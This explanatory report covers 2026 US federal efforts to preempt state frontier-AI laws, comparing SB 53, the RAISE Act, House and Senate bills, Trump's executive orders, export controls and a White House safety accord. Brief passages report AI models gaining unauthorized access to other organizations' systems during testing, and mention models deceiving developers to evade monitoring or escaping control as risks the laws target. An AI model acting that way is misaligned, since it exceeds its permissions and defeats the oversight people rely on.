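The White House appeared to want something lighter. Its National AI Policy Framework of 20 March recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Federal AI Preemption Is Still Aspirational*, a briefing for corporate compliance teams. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The framework was only a recommendation, so Congress still had to write a bill, and the members who tried were looking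 for votes from both parties.

### What California and New York require

The state laws most directly at stake are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

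The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from June 2026, shows what both laws would require of a company that has passed the training threshold and earned $2 billion last year. The company must publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments.

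The company must also report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations. California also protects employees who report wrongdoing and requires the company to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. New York requires the company to keep an up-to-date filing on who owns it.

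These laws mostly require disclosure and leave companies a lot of discretion. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls SB 53 light-touch by design and regards that as a strength. The drawback, in Bullock's view, is that a company can comply without disclosing much. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, whose published framework describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. A federal law that replaced SB 53 could therefore give a company more duties than it had before.

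Other states were following the same approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar legislation in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The Illinois measure, SB 315, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside audits.

### The three proposals

The House produced two texts, a discussion draft in June and a narrower bill in July. Senators were negotiating a third proposal in September but had not published it.

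| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), joined by two more members of each party | The same six House members | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) led the talks |
| Companies covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in annual revenue; most duties start at $500 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Developers of the most advanced models |
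| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, licensed audits | Similar, plus registration and obedience to emergency orders | Duty of care; government could block a release |
| Highest civil fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not public |
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents | State AI laws; exact scope not public |
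| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date | Not public |
| Carve-outs | General laws, common-law claims, laws on deployed systems | General laws, use and deployment, protection of minors, state purchasing | Not public |
| Last recorded step | Discussion draft released on 4 June | Sent to committee on 23 July; a committee chair said in September that it would not advance | Still under negotiation in September |

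### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. Trahan, the Democrat who joined him, has said that she decided to act because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The part that would replace state law deals with catastrophic risk, while other parts cover jobs, cybersecurity and research.

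The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

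Many of the duties closely follow SB 53. A large developer would publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on each new model, and tell the government about safety incidents within 15 days. The main addition is a system of licensed private assessors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Every six months, a large developer would need an assessor to check that it was obeying the law and managing catastrophic risk adequately. The assessor would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records.

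The assessor could find a company's precautions acceptable only if they concluded that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Because this test sets no fixed limit on risk, an assessor could accept a considerable risk from a model with very large expected benefits.

The assessors would answer to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could license assessors, revoke their licenses and write detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock considers this a major advantage over Illinois's audit law, which gives no agency explicit power to write rules. AI companies would choose and pay their own auditors, so without such rules, auditors might compete to be the least demanding. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15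 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and sue over violations. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. States could help enforce the federal rules but could not write stricter ones. A federal administration that wanted light enforcement could take over a case and settle it on easy terms.

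### How far the June draft would reach

The preemption clause bars states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office says this would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, since the draft has its own versions of their main duties. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

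The draft would remove other state duties without a binding replacement. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office says the draft would override this law so that transparency rules apply only to frontier developers, sparing start-ups and open-source projects. The draft would also override part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would develop voluntary standards instead.

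The draft leaves alone state laws of general application, common-law claims, and rules on activities after a model is deployed. But the line between development and deployment is hard to draw, because companies often change how a product behaves by changing how they train the model. For example, a state law that forbids offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm would regulate a product already on the market, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

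Bullock thinks courts would probably look at what such a law does in practice. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Supreme Court held in *National Meat Association v. Harris* that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state regulate. By the same reasoning, a state could not escape preemption by describing a training rule as a product rule.

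On this reading, Bullock expects the draft to override several state measures that have little to do with catastrophic risk. These include a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's SB 189, which replaced a stricter law on algorithmic bias. The draft might also override some child-safety laws on chatbots but not others. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious about the draft's reach. It expects the greatest effect on frontier laws such as SB 53, but agrees that the clause could cover rules on training or pre-release testing.

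The three-year limit makes the draft much narrower than the ten-year moratorium of 2025. But if Trump signed it in December 2026, states could not enforce new rules on AI development until December 2029, almost a year into the next president's term. Bullock worries more about the laws states might pass in that period than about existing ones, since AI capabilities and their risks are likely to grow.

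### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Even so, the newspaper considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had stepped in when Congress failed to act on technology, and that the draft would stop them from responding to new harms. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, a statement for the same group, MacKenzie warned that protections for artists, children and civil rights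 were at stake. That overstates the threat to general civil rights law, which the draft preserves. The warning is more convincing about laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train their models.

The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the bipartisan approach and the attention to catastrophic risk. But its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the draft offered too little to justify preemption and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that no other bill had a better framework for frontier safety, but concluded that the draft would do more harm than good without a narrower preemption clause.

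Trahan said the draft would bring "real accountability" to the most powerful systems without smothering innovation. She also said it protected workers. The draft would require employers to give 60 days' notice of any mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, with details of AI's role. Her office presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject. On preemption, the sponsors argued for greater uniformity in a joint op-ed, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They also wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

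The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments from experts and the public before the bill's formal introduction. Trahan's office signaled to critics that it might strengthen the draft's whistleblower protections, which covered only people who reported a violation of federal law. It was also open to clearer penalties for companies that ignored an assessor's findings.

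### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which concentrated on frontier safety and left out the June draft's provisions on workers and whistleblowers. The bill was referred that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) described it as part of the broader June framework.

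The sponsors answered much of the criticism of the preemption clause by narrowing it. Instead of displacing all state laws on AI development, the bill would displace only state requirements that developers disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report safety incidents. It explicitly protects state laws on harms to minors. California could apparently keep its law requiring summaries of training data, because those summaries are not about catastrophic risk, and Texas could keep its ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material.

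The clause might even leave room for tougher state laws that make developers pay for catastrophes. Nothing in the three areas clearly rules out such laws, although a state could not require a developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes.

In return, the sponsors dropped the three-year limit on preemption. If a future Congress did nothing, preemption would lapse under the June draft but continue under the July bill.

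Preemption would also apply to more companies than the federal duties would. The bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, but its safety duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small laboratory could use less computing power to train a biology model that could help someone make a weapon. It would not have to file a federal safety report, and its state could not require one. Commerce officials could raise the training threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the duties to smaller training runs as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

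The federal duties became stricter between the June draft and the July bill. The draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, but the bill gives them 72 hours, as New York does. The bill also adds the case of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which the state laws cover and the draft left out. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department every year and disclose their main owners, much as New York requires.

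The outside checks vary with a company's size over the previous three years:

- With more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, a developer needs a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own safety framework.
- With more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, it also needs a licensed assessor to judge whether its precautions are good enough, at least every six months.

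### The power to stop a model

The July bill's biggest addition is an emergency power. The secretary of commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after making a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. To continue the suspension, the secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. The company could then challenge the final order in federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully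 could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill is far from light regulation, but it would also limit the government. No official, including the president, could use any other legal route to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, without such a law, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from public use. AI companies might therefore see the bill as protection against improvised orders as well as a new burden.

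The bill is weaker on dangers that are serious but not imminent. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its assessor how it planned to respond to recommendations, and the assessor would give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The bill sets no specific fine for an inadequate response, but it would require the Commerce Department to write rules on when developers must take corrective action. The sponsors' November revision would add corrective orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the July bill as progress but did not endorse it as written.

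### The Senate's plans

The Senate draft could have gone further, because its duty of care would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model's release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan, relying on a Reuters report, writes that negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

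The Reuters account rests on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, so the final terms could have been quite different. According to Reuters, Cruz, who had led the campaign for the 2025 moratorium, was now discussing a bill that would give Washington more control over AI companies than any state had. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, but in September he said the committee might hold one after all.

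Cruz would not accept every proposal for government testing. On 29 September he blocked an attempt to speed passage of a bill to create an AI Safety Board, which included 45 days of access to models before their release. His objection did not settle what he would accept in a negotiated bill that also overrode state laws. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced another bill to test frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

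### One company under each proposal

The hypothetical company from the start of this section earned $2 billion last year. Suppose it also earned $4 billion over the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI. It would count as a large developer under both state laws and both House texts, but its revenue would be too low for the July bill's top tier.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
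|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required within a year | Required within a year |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| A thief copies the model's weights and someone is injured as a result | Report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| A thief copies the weights but nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
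| Outside review | None | Licensed assessor every six months | Independent auditor every year |
| Ownership filing | New York | None | Commerce Department |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The June draft would relax New York's reporting deadline but require the company to report thefts even when they cause no harm, which neither state law does on the Future of Privacy Forum's reading. It would also subject the company to a licensed assessor for the first time. Under the July bill, the company would need only an auditor to check whether it kept its promises, not whether those promises were adequate. It would also need a licensed assessor once its three-year revenue passed $5 billion.

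The July bill would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in force, because they fall outside its three areas. Its effect on the rest of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is less clear. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones, states could not enforce most of either law. If it means duties created after the bill's enactment, both laws could stay in force, and developers would have to obey both the state and federal rules. The sponsors' earlier plan to federalize these laws suggests they intended the first meaning, but a court might have to decide.

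Under the Senate draft, the company would have a federal duty of care instead of its state duties, and the government could stop it from releasing its next model. No published text shows whether the company would still have to produce a safety framework. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the company's state duties without adding federal ones. All these proposals would move authority from the states to Washington, but only the moratorium would have made regulation of this company clearly lighter.

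New federal duties might still have little effect. Both House texts depend on rules and enforcement by the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, backed the moratorium in 2025. Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks the legal powers would be worth creating for when officials are more willing to use them.

Both House texts would also leave a gap at the start, because preemption would begin on enactment but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If Trump signed the June draft in December 2026, a large developer could immediately stop following California's and New York's framework rules and would not need a federal framework until December 2027. Preemption and the federal duty would both expire in December 2029, so the developer would have three years without the state rules and as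 little as two years under the federal one.

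## What can the administration settle without Congress?

Since December 2025, President Trump has directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, asked companies for early access to their most capable models, and signed a safety agreement with six of those companies. His officials have also used export controls to force two models off the market. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress, so Republicans will not lose them when their majority ends in January. But a president can easily reverse most of them, and none can cancel a state law by itself.

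### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, shortly after the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), states that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and gives instructions to four federal agencies.

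| Agency | Instruction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a review that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 |
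| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |

The broadband money comes from the program that Senator Cruz tried to use in the summer of 2025. Trump's condition applies only to "non-deployment funds", which pay for things other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. He also told all agencies to consider putting similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

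Trump also asked two of his advisers to recommend a preemption law to Congress, and the White House published its framework in March 2026. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data center matters, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

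The attorney general announced the task force on time, in a Justice Department memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). It is less clear what the other three agencies have produced. The law firm Baker Botts, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, advised companies to watch how broad the Commerce Department's review was and which legal theory the FTC chose.

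### The Colorado case

The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado two weeks earlier over SB 24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The law would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". A system counted as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about areas like jobs, education or health care.

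According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI claimed that the law violated free speech, was too vague, discriminated by race and sex, and regulated business far outside Colorado. The Justice Department took up only the discrimination claim, which rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It intervened under a civil rights statute that covers equal protection, which may explain why it left the other claims to xAI.

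Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. The department argued that Colorado could hold a company liable for the gap alone, even if nobody intended it. To avoid liability, the company would adjust the tool to recommend more women. The department said this would discriminate against men, since each job can go to only one person. It also objected to the law's exemption for AI systems that companies use to increase diversity.

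Colorado could reply that the law required reasonable care, not equal results, and that federal employment law has long let workers challenge practices with unequal effects. No court ruled on the question before the state rewrote the law. The parties had asked the judge to suspend the case because legislators might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, and Colorado agreed not to enforce it in the meantime.

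The legislature then passed SB 189, a less demanding replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. For the first three years, the state must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The National Law Review attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. Colorado had already postponed the original law in August 2025, before Trump signed his order, so that pressure was not the only cause.

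The administration may still get a ruling. The law firm McDermott reported in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* that both xAI and the Justice Department were expected to challenge SB 189 as well. Under the court's order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado completes its rules to ask for an injunction. If this applies to the rules for SB 189, which are due by 1 January 2027, the deadline could fall in late January.

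But a victory on equal protection would do little to weaken the main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because they do not require companies to correct differences between racial groups or sexes. xAI's free-speech argument against forced disclosure would threaten those laws more, but the Justice Department did not adopt it in Colorado.

### Why an order cannot replace a statute

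An executive order cannot override state law by itself, because it only tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to regulate that subject.

Trump acknowledged in his order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and presented the other measures as a way to restrain states until then. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the administration may be turning to lawsuits because it has failed to get preemption through Congress.

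Consider again the state that requires chatbot companies to report serious injuries within three days. Under Trump's order, a company would have to keep reporting while federal officials tried to remove the rule by other means:

- The Commerce Department could call the rule onerous and withhold broadband money. The state could give up the money and keep its rule.
- The Justice Department could sue, perhaps arguing that the rule forces companies to speak against their will. The rule would stay in force unless a court blocked it.
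- The FCC could adopt a 30-day standard and declare that it overrides the state's. Opponents would ask a court whether Congress had ever given the FCC power over AI models.

The FTC's part of the order would not help against a state law that requires companies to report injuries, because reporting an injury does not change a model's answers. The FTC's theory concerns state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful answers. Under that theory, an altered answer deceives the customer, so the company cannot obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception.

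Even where the theory fits, the policy statement Trump requested from the FTC could not override state law. It would only explain how the agency understands existing law. Alston & Bird (2026), in an overview of US AI policy, describe the FTC's task as issuing regulations, which would be a stronger measure because a valid regulation can override state law.

The FCC tried something similar in 2017, when it voted to repeal federal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and barred states from adopting their own. Two years later a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules, because the FCC had no authority to impose it. The FCC's authority over AI models is even less certain, since its main job is to regulate communications networks.

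Conditions on grants carry a similar risk. In Trump's first term, the Justice Department tried to withhold police grants from cities that would not help with immigration enforcement. Several federal appeals courts ruled that Congress had not authorized the conditions, but another sided with the government. Congress has much more freedom to attach conditions to federal money for states.

Lawsuits are slow as well. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction. The order does not require a referral, so the task force can save some time by choosing its own targets, but it still needs a judge to grant the injunction.

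States have continued to act. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

### Early access and export controls

In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order included an explicit statement that it did not create a licensing requirement. On its face, it was light regulation, because a company could apparently refuse access and still release its model.

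Events that month made the word "voluntary" harder to accept. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

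Export controls can affect American customers as well as foreign ones. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners, even inside the United States. A company that offers a model to the general public can't easily tell which users are foreign, so it may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

Whether this is licensing depends on what happens when a company says no. A license is permission a company must have before it acts. If officials can stop a release whenever they are dissatisfied, a cautious company will seek their approval first, whatever the order says about licensing. But two episodes do not prove that every new frontier model needs approval, and the restriction on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because the administration was still refusing to release information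 about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

These events complicate the claim that federal policy is light. A company faces few standing federal duties and no routine fines for a poor safety plan. But federal officials can take its best product off the market at short notice, which California and New York cannot do under their frontier AI laws. A business might prefer a stricter law to a lighter policy that officials can suddenly tighten, if the law provided published standards and a right to a hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would.

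### The Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits the description of light regulation much better. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which some reports list as xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

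*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

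The original document set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced a timetable after the companies met with the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had created this group of senior officials in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

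A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If an auditor reports in March that a company's monitoring does not work, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The Accord provides no penalty if the committee does nothing, as *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) noted soon after the signing.

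Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President Vance likewise said that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which signed the Accord, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for Congress or regulators to make its measures compulsory later.

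The first deadline falls three days before the new Congress begins, but there is no good evidence that the administration chose it for that reason. The reported White House statement does not mention Congress, and neither Stan nor The Jerusalem Post quotes an official linking the deadline to it. The companies signed the Accord five weeks before the election, and the January deadlines fall after Democrats take control. The News International mentioned voters' concerns before the midterms but did not attribute that motive to any official.

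Basu offers a better-supported explanation, that the Accord was Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The Accord's monitoring commitments directly address this problem.

The Accord may still influence the next Congress. Companies with auditors in place could argue that they need no new law, while Democrats could argue that a law would only require what the companies have already promised. The Accord also leaves state law intact, so a state attorney general might be able to sue a company for deception if it claimed to have working controls that it knew it lacked.

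### How long each measure could last

President Biden's AI policy shows how quickly a successor can reverse such measures. Biden signed a major AI order in October 2023, building on voluntary commitments from 15 companies. When Apple joined them in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

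Trump's own measures have different weak points.

| Measure | Trump or his successor | Courts | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Can revoke it with a signature | Can block unlawful actions taken under it | Can override it by statute |
| Federal lawsuits against states | Can drop them, though companies can continue their own | Decide whether the state law stands | Can end some disputes by authorizing the state laws |
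| Conditions on grants | Can withdraw them | Can strike down conditions that Congress did not authorize | Can forbid or approve them |
| June 2026 order | Can revoke it with a signature | Have little to rule on while access is voluntary | Can require testing or forbid it |
| Export controls on models | Can lift them or impose new ones | Can review them only in limited ways | Can narrow or widen the power |
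| The Accord | Can abandon it, as can any company | Have no binding duty to enforce | Can replace it with binding duties |

Until January 2029, Congress could do any of this only with Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

A court judgment could last much longer than the order that led to it. If the Supreme Court held that a state's AI discrimination law violated equal protection, neither a new president nor an ordinary act of Congress could revive the law. A judgment that a state law interfered too much with interstate commerce would be less secure, because Congress can authorize state regulation that would otherwise be invalid.

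If the courts upheld it, an FCC reporting standard would also be harder to remove than an executive order. A later commission would normally have to propose the repeal, consider public comments and justify its decision, which could take a year or more.

States' own decisions may last too. If a future president revokes the December order, Colorado's legislature would still have to pass a new law to restore its old, stricter rules.

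Congress granted the power behind the export controls by statute, so it will remain after Trump leaves office unless Congress changes the law. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. A president who favored strict AI regulation could use the same power in 2029 to hold back a model until its developer accepted safety conditions.

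## Is one light national rule better than stricter state rules?

The case for overriding state AI laws is that AI companies should face the same rules across the country and that those rules should be light. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, and most arguments support only one. The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026, for example, would have set a single strict rule. States can also regulate lightly, each in its own way. Utah, which Alvarez describes as light-touch, has a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test a product for a limited time with some rules relaxed.

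### What many state laws cost

Every new state law has a fixed cost, because a company must find out whether the law applies and what it requires. If that costs $20,000 per state, a company that sells a chatbot in ten states pays $200,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million but 0.01% for a company that earns $2 billion, so small firms have the best claim to relief.

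The extra cost of complying with several states' rules depends on how the rules differ. If three states require injury reports within three, 15 and 30 days, a company can report every injury within three days and obey all of them. If each state defines an injury differently and requires its own form and auditor, the company has to do much of the work three times.

There is little evidence on what state AI laws cost. Alvarez opposes preemption but accepts that small companies' worries about cost and complexity "may not be baseless", though he gives no figures. The best-known estimate for a similar problem comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by large technology companies, which calculated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost $1 trillion more over ten years than a single federal law. That estimate is a poor guide to AI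 because the foundation assumed that every state would pass a broad privacy law, and because AI laws cover different companies and duties.

The number of state bills also makes the burden look heavier than it is. States adopted only about 100 AI measures in 2025, roughly a tenth of the number of bills, and several of those ask little or nothing of AI developers. The Cato Institute gives seven examples:

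- **New York** requires state agencies to publish details of their automated decision tools.
- **New Jersey** adopted a resolution urging AI companies to make voluntary commitments on whistleblowers.
- **North Dakota** bans people from using AI-powered robots to stalk or harass others.
- **Arkansas** settled who owns content that AI generates.
- **Montana** requires a risk policy from anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure.
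- **Oregon** forbids AI agents to use titles such as "registered nurse".
- **Texas** passed a broad AI law, but it protects companies that find their own violations and follow a recognized risk program.

Only the last two would clearly matter to a typical chatbot company. The Cato Institute chose these laws to illustrate different approaches, so they may not be representative. But as a libertarian think tank, it has no obvious reason to play down the burden of regulation.

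Alvarez noted in November 2025 that few state protections had yet taken effect. At that point, most of the costs and benefits of state AI laws were still forecasts.

Legislators can also exempt small firms without preempting state laws, as California and New York did in their frontier AI laws. The concern about small firms is a stronger argument against California's law on training-data summaries, which doesn't exempt them.

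### One state deciding for the country

Supporters of a national rule also object to California's influence. A company that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily build a separate one for California, so it may follow California's rules everywhere. People in Ohio would then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. When California adopted SB 53, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said Congress should now "advance a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

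Courts offer little protection against this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. Opponents of California's AI rules would therefore have a better chance in Congress than in court, because Congress has the constitutional power to regulate commerce between states.

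But this objection undercuts the one about cost. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they follow one set of rules, not 50. They can then object only that the rules are too strict or that the wrong legislature wrote them.

States can also make their laws more alike by copying each other. New York's frontier law closely resembles California's. States could even converge on light regulation, since the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council offers legislators a model AI law built around sandboxes. But this uniformity is incomplete, as Illinois added outside audits that California and New York do not require.

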